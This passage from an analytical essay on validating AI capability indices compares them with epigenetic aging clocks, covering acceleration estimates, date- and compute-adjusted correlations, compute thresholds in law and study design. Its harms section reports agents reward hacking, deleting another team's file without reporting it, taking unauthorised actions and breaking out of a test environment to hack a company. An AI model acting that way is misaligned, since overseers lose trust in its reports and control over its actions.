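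To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the highest-scoring setting of each of its models and keeps only the models that set a new record. It then fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast in the later period. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three previous models marked the break between the lines.

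That wide range comes from a small number of models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic still considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about 1 point above the line through earlier Anthropic models (a date-adjusted score of +1.0), compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview (+5.8).

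A real change in slope could still have many causes. Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, and all of its reasons came from outside the index. The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. The slope also reflected work done with earlier models, since Mythos Preview couldn't have helped to build itself. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. When Anthropic followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions, it found that the contributions were smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

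The system card also gives examples of why Anthropic didn't think Mythos Preview could replace its researchers. In one, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, many of them repeats of identical code. It recorded a lucky measurement as a new best, which would have raised its score on a benchmark that kept the best result.

METR examined the same question between August and October 2026 and reached a different conclusion about the later period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

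The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Some of the acceleration is an error in the index if the earlier scores were too low, but 1.4 may be the misleading figure if other developers tune their models more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

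Outsiders can't currently resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A better outcome for this use would be the time comparable research projects take with and without AI, measured by someone who can publish the results.

### Outcomes from near to far

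Candidate outcomes range from tests that resemble work to statistics about whole economies. The table lists the nearest first. The delays are rough estimates of the time from a model's release to a usable result.

| Outcome | What it measures | Delay | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated professional work (GDPval) | How often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's | Days to weeks | Choice of tasks, graders' tastes |
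| Real freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Share of projects a model completes acceptably | Weeks | Choice of projects, the tools a model gets |
| Randomised trials with workers | Change in speed or quality when people have AI | Months | Workers' skill and training, who agrees to take part |
| Live product experiments | Change in behaviour when some users get a new model | Weeks to months | Response speed, interface, tone |
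| Security incidents | Real breaches and unauthorised actions | Months or more | Amount of use, permissions, detection, reporting |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Months to years | Prices, marketing, competition, supply of computing power |
| National productivity | Output per hour of work | Years | Adoption, investment, the business cycle |

OpenAI's GDPval compares professionals' work samples with a model's. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, report that GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, matched or beat the professionals 74.9% of the time. They object that benchmarks of this kind ignore how bad the failures are. They had a coding version of GPT-5.2 write 20 scripts for a 2016 statistics competition, in which each script had to analyse 7,700 datasets. Three didn't run, eight had errors similar to those of mid-ranked human entries, and two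 had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

A win rate counts an error of that size the same as a near miss. An analyst would notice such a large error, so a moderate one might do more damage in practice. Newer models probably fail less often, but the objection applies to any outcome that records only wins and losses. A validation study could address this by recording the cost of fixing each failure.

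The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work because its tasks are real freelance projects. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous version of Fable. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, scores rose only from 83.5% for Fable 5.1 to 89.3% for Fable 5.2. Differences between models are harder to detect when scores are close to the maximum, and on these figures scores on freelance projects are still well below it.

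Both of these outcomes are themselves benchmarks, so they are quick and cheap to measure, but developers can tune models to them. They can also be components of the index that a researcher wants to validate. An index that includes GDPval will correlate with it partly for that reason, so the researcher would have to remove GDPval and refit the index before testing the correlation.

Neither outcome shows what happens when people use a model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters by reanalysing a medical trial. Language models identified the right condition 95% of the time when doctors wrote the question and included all the information. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions, and to 64% when the information came out over a conversation. Only 34% of real users identified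 the right condition with a model's help.

A better benchmark could reproduce the patients' questions and the conversations, which account for 31 of the 61 percentage points lost. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, which a test of the model alone can't measure. This split comes from one trial, and Raman and colleagues warn that it may not generalise. In software, where a program either runs or doesn't, the human part of the loss may be smaller. But the trial is a good reason not to assume a model's rank on simulated work will match its rank in use.

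In a live product experiment, a company gives a new model to a random group of customers, keeps everyone else on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. These experiments can be very large, but they measure only what the company chose to record. People may come back more often because a model is faster or more flattering, so repeat use is a doubtful measure of capability.

Revenue is less directly tied to capability, and prices tend to fall as models improve. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A customer who bought the same number of tokens from the better model would pay 20% less, so revenue would fall as capability rose unless customers bought enough extra tokens to make up for it. A study that uses revenue would at least need to record prices and usage separately.

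### Why national productivity is a poor test

National productivity is perhaps the outcome people care about most and the least useful one for validating an index, because it depends on how much people use the models as well as on how good the models are. If output per hour grew at its usual rate in a year when the best models improved enormously on almost every test, that would not show that the tests were meaningless.

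Suppose workers use AI in 5% of their working hours and produce 30% more in those hours. Total output per hour is then 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% higher than it would be without AI. This effect grows to 2.25% if a better model raises the gain to 45% and use stays the same, or if the model stays the same and use grows to 7.5% of hours. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart from national output per hour, and they might miss either one, because 0.75 percentage points is well within the range of ordinary changes in productivity growth.

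Adoption can lag behind capability for years. Firms have to buy the tools, check that they are safe for customers' data, train staff and reorganise work around them, all of which takes time that could have gone into production. The national figure also comes out only once a quarter and covers every model in use, so it can't be used to tell whether a model that scores 155 does more good than one that scores 150, which is what most users of an index want to know.

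Supporters of an index might also make the opposite mistake and treat a jump in productivity growth as confirmation, although heavy investment or a change in which industries were growing could produce the same jump. Firm-level data would be more useful, because a researcher could compare firms that adopted different models at different times.

### What mortality does better, and worse

Aging researchers avoid much of this difficulty by using death as their main outcome. The outcomes in the table above are all less clearly defined. For example, "acceptable work" depends on a client's standards, and companies may disagree about whether a problem is a security incident or a bug.

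But deaths take years to observe. The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium recommends large studies with more than ten years of follow-up, which is far too long for AI models. Mortality also doesn't capture how healthy people were before they died. Someone who spends their last 15 years with dementia may die at the same age as someone who stays healthy until the end, and testing a clock only against mortality doesn't show whether it can tell them apart. This is why the consortium also recommends outcomes such as frailty, disability, and physical and mental function.

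A capability index needs to be tested against several outcomes for a similar reason. No single outcome covers everything people want from a model, and those further removed from the model's own work depend too much on things other than capability. A sensible rule is to pick the outcome closest to the model's work that still includes whatever the decision depends on. A law firm choosing a model might run a trial with its own lawyers, since a test without them would leave out how they check and use the drafts. For a forecast of how soon AI could do freelance work without supervision, the Remote Labor Index may be close enough.

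### Why harms need outcomes of their own

An index that predicts useful work may fail to predict harm, or may predict it in the wrong direction. Greater capability can reduce a model's careless mistakes but also make it more able to do damage. Harm also depends on how the developer trained the model and what safeguards it added, which a capability index doesn't measure.

Cheating is one harm for which comparable data now exist. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, published rates of reward hacking, in which an AI agent appears to succeed without doing the task properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant run five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report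 it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

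These rates don't follow capability closely. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November, yet it cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The seven best-ranked models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that the developer matters a lot. Someone should check whether cheating still declines with capability across all 20 models in the test. Even if it does, a buyer worried about cheating would learn more from the cheating rate than from the index.

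Cheating can also raise a model's capability score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on security tasks and found that they passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If an index includes tasks like these and nobody checks for cheating, the same behaviour can raise a model's score and cause harm when people use the model.

A cheating rate is still a near outcome, because the total harm also depends on how many tasks people give a model and how much damage each failure does. A model that cheats on 0.8% of tasks will cheat 80,000 times in ten million tasks, while one that cheats on 8% will cheat 8,000 times in 100,000 tasks.

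Real incidents are further along, but they are hard to count fairly. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The month before, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a security test. Both cases came to light because someone was testing the agents. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a raw count could make the more careful company look worse. Incidents per million tasks, under a shared definition and with similar monitoring, would be a fairer outcome, but nobody seems to publish that rate yet.

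Researchers cannot wait for the worst harms to happen before testing an index. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tests, above the 0.80 mark the company treats as notable, but called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging biological risk. It was also increasingly concerned that another automated test, on DNA design, was not a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work in practice. Anthropic therefore also had experts and non-experts probe how far the model could help with dangerous projects. Performance in supervised exercises like these is probably the closest outcome to real harm against which anyone can test an index of biological risk.

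## Testing what the index adds to release date and training compute

A clock can be very good at estimating age and poor at predicting death. *A unified framework for systematic curation and evaluation of aging biomarkers* (Ying, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) introduced Biolearn, software that runs many clocks on the same data, and used it to compare 39 biomarkers in more than 20,000 people. Among traditional clocks, accuracy at predicting chronological age had no detectable relationship with accuracy at predicting death (R = 0.12, P = 0.67). A version of Horvath's clock for skin and blood estimated age best, explaining 88% of the variation in age, while GrimAge2, a successor to GrimAge, had the strongest association with death.

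The correlation is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because each data point is a clock, not a person. An R of 0.12 with a P of 0.67 implies only about 15 clocks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.6. This interval excludes a very close relationship but not a moderate one in either direction.

### Why a better age predictor can be a worse health predictor

Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, built many clocks of different accuracy using 13,661 samples from 14 cohorts. Their training sets ranged from 335 samples to more than 12,000. Clocks trained on more data were more accurate, and the best had a typical error of about two years. The researchers then tested whether age acceleration was associated with death in two groups of older Scots, using only clocks that had not been trained on the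 group being tested. One group was born in 1921 (436 people, 386 deaths) and the other in 1936 (906 people, 214 deaths).

The statistical evidence for a link between age acceleration and death weakened as the training sets grew. The table compares the two oldest clocks with the two that had the most training data. Elastic net is a penalised regression that drops most sites, and BLUP gives every site a small weight. The hazard ratios are for five years of age acceleration, with 95% intervals in brackets.

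| Clock | Born 1921 | Born 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Hannum | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) |
| Horvath | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) |
| Elastic net, largest training set | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) |
| BLUP, largest training set | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) |

One reason is that a clock's only information about health is in its errors, so a clock that predicted age perfectly would provide none. Zhang and colleagues estimated that methylation across all the sites on the chip could account for nearly all the variation in age, so such a clock is possible in principle.

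The other reason is that the errors of weaker clocks, which were trained on little data, partly reflect the mix of white cells in the blood. Each kind of white cell has its own methylation pattern, and the mix is related to the risk of death. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for measured cell counts, the hazard ratio in the 1936 group fell from 1.18 to 1.11 for the Hannum clock and from 1.19 to 1.14 for Horvath's. An ordinary blood count would therefore provide some of the same information about mortality risk as these early clocks.

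The BLUP clock fits this account less well, since its hazard ratios are the highest in the table. However, its readings vary only about half as much as Horvath's, so a five-year difference is a larger step relative to their spread. Per standard deviation, its hazard ratio is about 1.13 in both groups, compared with roughly 1.13 and 1.25 for Horvath's. The link with death clearly weakened for the elastic net clock. It may only have become harder to detect for the BLUP clock, but two cohorts are too few to settle this.

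A clock trained on age gives the most weight to the markers that change most with age. This makes sense if those markers also reveal the most about differences between people of the same age, which Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024) call the identical-association assumption. In *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, they prove that testing this assumption requires data on outcomes, not just ages and markers from a single point in time. Similarly, a table of benchmark scores and release dates, however large, can't show whether an AI index predicts consequences among models released on the same date.

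Some measures of biological age pass this kind of test. *A Biomarker-based Biological Age in UK Biobank* found that adding biological age to chronological age improved predictions of both death and hospital admission. Biological age accounted for 67% of the two measures' combined effect on death. Clocks trained on health also tend to predict outcomes better than clocks trained on age. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* found that second- and third-generation clocks predicted death better in an Italian cohort than the Horvath and Hannum clocks, which were trained on age.

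### Why a raw correlation proves little

Newer AI models score higher on a capability index, and they were also released when more people had heard of AI, more data centres were running and better software existed for using them. Almost any outcome that grew over the same years will therefore correlate with the index, just as grey hair correlates with death because both become more likely with age.

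*An integrative study of five biological clocks in somatic and mental health* shows how large this effect can be in aging clocks. Its methylation clock had a correlation of 0.95 with chronological age, and its protein clock had one of 0.85. Two such clocks would correlate with each other at about 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 even if age were the only thing they shared. After the researchers removed the part of each clock that age predicted, these two were not significantly correlated. Only three of the ten pairs of clocks were still significantly correlated, and the largest of those correlations was 0.19.

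### How to remove the trend

The remedy, which clock researchers also use, is a partial correlation. It shows whether models that score higher than expected for their release date also do better on the outcome than expected for that date. Suppose a researcher has the index score, release date and outcome for 40 models, where the outcome is the share of freelance projects each model completes acceptably. The researcher works out each model's date-adjusted score, fits a second line to remove the date trend from the outcomes, and correlates the adjusted scores with the adjusted outcomes.

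With straight lines, the raw correlations are enough to calculate it:

partial correlation = (r_io − r_id × r_od) ÷ √((1 − r_id²)(1 − r_od²))

Here r_io is the correlation between index and outcome, r_id between index and date, and r_od between outcome and date. Take an invented case in which index and outcome have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with release date:

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 ÷ 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

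If release date has a correlation of 0.85 with both the index and the outcome, date alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72 between them, so most of the 0.80 correlation could be due to date. The index alone explains 64% of the variation in the outcome, release date alone explains 72%, and the two together explain 74%. The index's incremental validity over release date is therefore about two percentage points.

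How much the index adds to release date depends on how strongly the index and the outcome each correlate with date. The raw correlation between index and outcome is 0.80 in every row below.

| Correlation of index and of outcome with date | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | −0.05 |

The partial correlation is also uncertain in small samples. With 40 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.28 has a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.55. A study would need around 100 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of that size. It would need more than 100 models in practice, because many share a developer or a parent model and so aren't independent.

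Index scores rose faster after 2024, so a straight line fitted to scores by release date would leave the oldest and newest models above it and those in the middle below it. If the outcome also sped up, its residuals would have the same pattern, and the two sets of residuals would correlate because the lines fit badly. To avoid this, a researcher can let the line bend or compare only models released in the same quarter. For an outcome that grows by a percentage each year, such as revenue, taking logarithms first also helps.

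Removing the date trend also makes noise a larger share of the variation that remains. Suppose 2% of the variation in raw index scores is noise, for a reliability of 0.98. If date explains 72% of the variation, noise makes up 2 of the remaining 28 percentage points, and the date-adjusted scores have a reliability of about 0.93. If date explained 95%, noise would make up 2 of the remaining 5 points, and the reliability would fall to 0.60. An index that tracks release date very closely therefore has a mild form of the clock problem, because error makes up much of the variation left after adjustment.

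### When the adjustment removes real progress

Adjusting for release date can make the index look less valid than it is. Release date stands in for the extra computing power, better data and better methods that developers put into later models. If those things improve a model's work, adjusting for date removes some of the real relationship between capability and outcomes. In an extreme case, all models released in the same month would be equally capable, and only capability would affect the outcome. The date-adjusted correlation would then be zero even though capability explained all the differences in outcome.

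This objection is right, so a low partial correlation can't show that an index is worthless. The slope, meaning the difference in outcome that goes with a one-point difference in the index, provides a partial check. If the index fully captured the only link between date and outcome, their correlation in the invented case would be 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The partial correlation would then be 0.57, and the slope would be the same before and after the adjustment. The correlation between date and outcome is actually 0.85, so either something else that changed over time moves with the outcome, or the index measures capability incompletely. The slope is therefore worth reporting as well as the correlations. If it barely changes, the adjustment has mainly narrowed the range of scores. If it falls sharply, as it does here from 0.80 to 0.28 standard deviations of outcome per standard deviation of index,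 the raw association depended on something other than what the index measures.

Which figure matters more depends on the use. A buyer choosing between models on sale in the same month needs the date-adjusted one, because the general trend doesn't help with that choice. A forecaster who wants to know what will happen as models improve is interested in the trend itself, so the raw figure is relevant, but the forecast should still have to beat one that uses the date alone. A study should report both figures whenever its models span more than a few months. With a narrower span there is little trend to remove, and the two will usually be close. (The same adjustment is useful for comparing indices with each other, which a later section covers.)

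### How much of a benchmark score is model size

Release date is one simple baseline, and the resources used to build a model are another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* controlled for parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. It used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The mean correlation between scores across pairs of tasks was 0.64.

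The thesis then fitted an S-shaped scaling law to each task, predicting a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, and correlated the residuals between tasks. The mean correlation fell to 0.48. Model size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but models that did well for their size on one task still tended to do well for their size on the others. This is encouraging for composite indices, which are built on the assumption that benchmarks share something worth measuring.

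Size alone was also a weak predictor, explaining between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Another experiment in the thesis compared size with two methods that used the models' scores on other tasks. For each of 19 tasks, it fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%. Size predicted worse than either of the other methods on every task. Its average squared error was 3.56, compared with 1.16 and 1.47 for the other two.

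The thesis is more sceptical about general capability. In a standard statistical analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of the variation they shared. The thesis argues that this factor is a proxy for size, but that seems too strong, since size explained only 47% of the variation in the factor.

The correlation of 0.48 may overstate what indices add to training compute. It is adjusted for parameter count, which leaves out how much text a model learned from. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so two models of the same size can differ more than tenfold in compute. Adjusting for compute might lower the correlation further. Many of the 4,395 models are also modified versions of the same base models, which would give them shared strengths. The thesis compares tests with other tests, so it doesn't show that what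 remains after adjusting for size predicts anything other than test scores.

### Why laws use training compute

Training compute already serves as a capability measure in law. The case for it began with research on scaling laws, which found that language models get better at predicting text at a regular rate as developers increase parameters, data and computation together. Developers can calculate compute before training ends, while an index needs a finished model, and they can't raise or lower compute by tuning a model to a test. A compute threshold also limits a law to companies with a lot of money. A supporter of California's law, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, argued that companies above its threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their most advanced models.

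That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of the requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

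New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a law passed in Illinois also starts in 2027. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, according to a summary by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The training compute of leading language models grew about tenfold every 1.2 years up to 2025, so a developer on that trend would cross the European threshold a little over a year before the American one.

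Lawmakers have also had doubts about compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards by model size without enough regard for whether the systems were used in high-risk settings. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes that veto and reports that OpenAI now wants national safety requirements to be "capability-based". ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. But amendments listed in a California State Assembly analysis excluded models below the threshold and left changes of scope to the legislature, with annual recommendations from a state agency.

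### What weakens compute as a measure of capability

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. As Orrick points out, cheaper computing and more investment will push more models over it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so some capable models will fall below it. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026, which is California's threshold, would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, or about a ninth of the threshold.

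A validation study can deal with part of this by using release date and training compute together. If better methods spread quickly to all developers, release date will serve as a proxy for them and compute will capture the rest. If one company keeps a method secret, its models will perform better than their release date and compute would predict. An index could add useful information in those cases.

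Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, and a reasoning model can use more of it on each answer. For example, extended thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's early ECI score by 4.4 points. Training compute can't predict any of that gain because it was the same with and without extended thinking.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 2 × 10²⁵, the small one may have much of the large one's skill at 4% of the compute. The small model's compute figure is 26 times higher if a rule or dataset includes the large model's compute in it.

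Finally, developers often don't publish their models' training compute. The Carnegie Endowment relied on outside analysts' estimates when it wrote in 2025 that only a few models exceeded California's threshold. Such estimates can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, an analyst who believes that a company ran 40,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40% of its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, will calculate a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips actually ran at 30%, the total was 0.93 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold.

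### Adding compute to the test

The full test compares three predictions of the outcome. The first uses release date, the second adds the logarithm of training compute, and the third adds the index. The index has incremental validity if the third prediction is more accurate than the second for AI models held out from fitting, preferably from other developers. Training compute rises with release date, so a few dozen models may be too few to separate their effects, but this matters less here because the test is for what the index adds to both.

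Inaccurate compute figures can make an index look better than it is. Suppose the outcome depends on compute and luck, and the index predicts the outcome only through its correlation with compute. Suppose also that compute correlates at 0.90 with the index and 0.80 with the outcome. With exact compute figures, the partial correlation between index and outcome, controlling for compute, is zero. With estimates that have a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.44, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence in favour of the index. Repeating the test on models whose developers disclose their compute would help, but most of those are open models, so the result might not apply to the leading closed ones.

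The earlier objection about date applies even more strongly to compute, because compute is one of the causes of capability. An index that added nothing to accurate compute figures could still be valid, but it would be an expensive way to get information the developer already had. Outsiders might have no other way to get it, since they can test any model on the market but the developer may never publish its compute figure. One advantage of compute as a baseline is that researchers have already related it to how productive people are when they work with a model, as the next section describes.

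## Running the outcome study

An outcome study records the readings first and then checks whether they predicted later outcomes. *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* (Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues, 2025) did this for 174 diseases in 18,859 people over ten years. Its design is worth copying because it tested every clock on the same people and diseases, against the same competing predictors.

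### Fourteen clocks and 174 diseases

The data came from Generation Scotland, a family-based study that recruited volunteers between 2006 and 2011 and took blood from most of them. The researchers calculated all 14 clocks with Biolearn, the software from the previous section, and used medical records to see who later fell ill. For each disease, they left out anyone who already had it when they joined, so the study tested only how well the clocks predicted new cases. They kept only diseases with at least 30 new cases. The median disease had 108, and hypertension, the most common, had 1,527.

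Age acceleration was the difference between each participant's clock age and the clock age predicted from their actual age and estimated mix of white blood cells. Because many participants were relatives, the calculation also accounted for how closely each pair was related.

Each clock then went through two tests per disease. The basic test adjusted for age and sex. The full test also adjusted for body mass index, smoking, alcohol, education and deprivation. A doctor can find out all of these without a blood test, so the full test measured the clock's incremental validity.

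A useless clock tested against 174 diseases at the usual 5% threshold would seem to predict about nine of them by chance. Mavrommatis and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by 174 (a Bonferroni correction) and counted only results with a p-value below 0.00029. At that threshold, 14 useless clocks would together produce fewer than one false finding on average.

| Clock | What its builders trained it to predict | Diseases predicted, basic test | Diseases predicted, full test |
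|---|---|---|---|
| Hannum | Age | 29 | 1 |
| Horvath | Age | 17 | 1 |
| PhenoAge | Phenotypic age | 54 | 22 |
| DunedinPACE | Pace of aging | 72 | 33 |
| GrimAge v2 | Mortality | 72 | 37 |

The 14 clocks produced 176 significant findings in the full test, only 9 of them from the seven first-generation clocks. Adjusting for lifestyle and social background removed all but one of the Hannum clock's findings and about half of GrimAge v2's.

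Counting significant findings exaggerates the gap between generations of clocks, because a modest difference in effect size can put most of one clock's results just below a strict significance threshold. On average, the first-generation clocks' effects, measured as log hazard ratios, were about half the size of the original GrimAge's. This difference is still large, and it supports training clocks on health rather than on age.

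Part of GrimAge's advantage may come from poor data on smoking. Participants reported their own smoking, while GrimAge includes an estimate of smoking from methylation. If people under-reported, the clock could correct the error and seem to improve predictions more than it would if their smoking histories were accurate. Inaccurate compute figures can inflate the apparent predictive value of a capability index in the same way.

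### A large hazard ratio and a small gain in accuracy

During the ten years, 842 participants died. GrimAge v2 had the strongest association with death, with a hazard ratio of 1.54 per standard deviation of age acceleration (95% interval 1.46 to 1.62). Someone two standard deviations ahead of another person of the same age and sex therefore had an estimated death rate about 2.4 times as high (1.54²).

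The clock added much less to the accuracy of predictions. Mavrommatis and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that, in a randomly chosen pair of one person who died within ten years and one who didn't, the model gave the higher risk to the person who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ordinary risk factors alone had an AUC of 0.851, and adding GrimAge v2 raised it to 0.865, which means about 14 more of every 1,000 such pairs would be ranked correctly.

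Both results can be true because most pairs of participants are easy to rank by risk of death without the clock. The participants were between 17 and 99 years old, and an 80-year-old is clearly more likely to die than a 25-year-old. The clock can help only with pairs whose risks look nearly equal based on age, smoking and the other factors.

A validation study of a capability index would have the same problem if its models spanned several years. The researcher should therefore also calculate accuracy for pairs of models released within, say, three months of each other, since those comparisons are closer to the choice a buyer faces.

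### Why effects need a common unit

Published hazard ratios for death can look very different simply because they describe different increases in the predictor.

| Predictor | Hazard ratio for death | Increase it describes |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoAge | 1.05 | One year |
| GrimAge | 1.10 | One year |
| DunedinPACE, in the Normative Aging Study | 1.26 | One standard deviation |
| DunedinPACE, in the Framingham Heart Study | 1.65 | One standard deviation |
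| MetaboHealth, a score based on substances in the blood | 2.73 | One point on a scale from −2 to 3 |
| A methylation risk score, in a German cohort | 10.95 | From a score of 0 or 1 to a score of 5 or more |

The German score's ratio compares people at opposite ends of its scale, while GrimAge's is per year of age acceleration, so the larger ratio doesn't make the German score ten times as good. The German ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3 to 39, because the study had only 61 deaths. GrimAge's ratio looks small because a year is a small step. If a standard deviation of GrimAge's age acceleration were 4.5 years, 1.10 per year would be 1.10^4.5 ≈ 1.54 per standard deviation.

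Studies that use the same unit still aren't fully comparable. The same clock, with the same unit and adjustments, gave a ratio of 1.26 in one American cohort and 1.65 in another. Four other studies of GrimAge, with different people and different adjustments, found ratios per standard deviation between 1.31 and 1.70. Testing all the clocks on one cohort, as Mavrommatis and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

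Standard deviations also depend on which models are in the study. Suppose each ECI point adds one percentage point to the share of freelance projects a model completes. The effect per standard deviation would be 4.9 percentage points among the twelve July 2026 models discussed earlier, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but 0.8 percentage points among the five August models. A study of an index should report the effect both per point and per standard deviation.

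### A protocol for a capability index

The clock study translates into the following steps.

| Step | In the clock study | For a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the measure | Used existing clock formulas | Fix the index version, benchmarks and model settings on a stated date |
| Fix the analysis | Used the same adjustments and threshold for every clock | Register the outcomes, models, adjustments and tests before collecting outcome data |
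| Keep outcomes out | Excluded people who already had the disease | Remove benchmarks that overlap with the outcome, and refit |
| Compare with a baseline | Added each clock to ordinary risk factors | Add the index to release date and training compute |
| Follow up | Counted new cases for ten years | Measure outcomes over the same period after each model's release |
| Report | Gave hazard ratios and changes in AUC | Give the effect per point and per standard deviation, and the gain in accuracy on models held out from fitting |

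Registration matters because an index study involves many choices. A researcher might try four outcomes, raw and date-adjusted scores, and a few ways of grouping models, and end up with 20 results. If the index were unrelated to the outcomes and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Correcting for 20 tests solves that problem but makes real correlations harder to detect. With 40 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level without the correction, and about 0.46 with it. A clock study with thousands of people has enough data to test 174 outcomes, but an index study should probably name one or two main outcomes and label the rest exploratory.

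Companies withdraw models, which complicates the follow-up. A study that kept only the models still on sale at the end would lose some of the failures and make the rest look better. Clock researchers have a standard method for this called censoring, in which a person who dies of something else contributes data only up to that date. The study can treat withdrawn models the same way, including data from each one up to the date it was withdrawn.

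### When the outcome is already in the index

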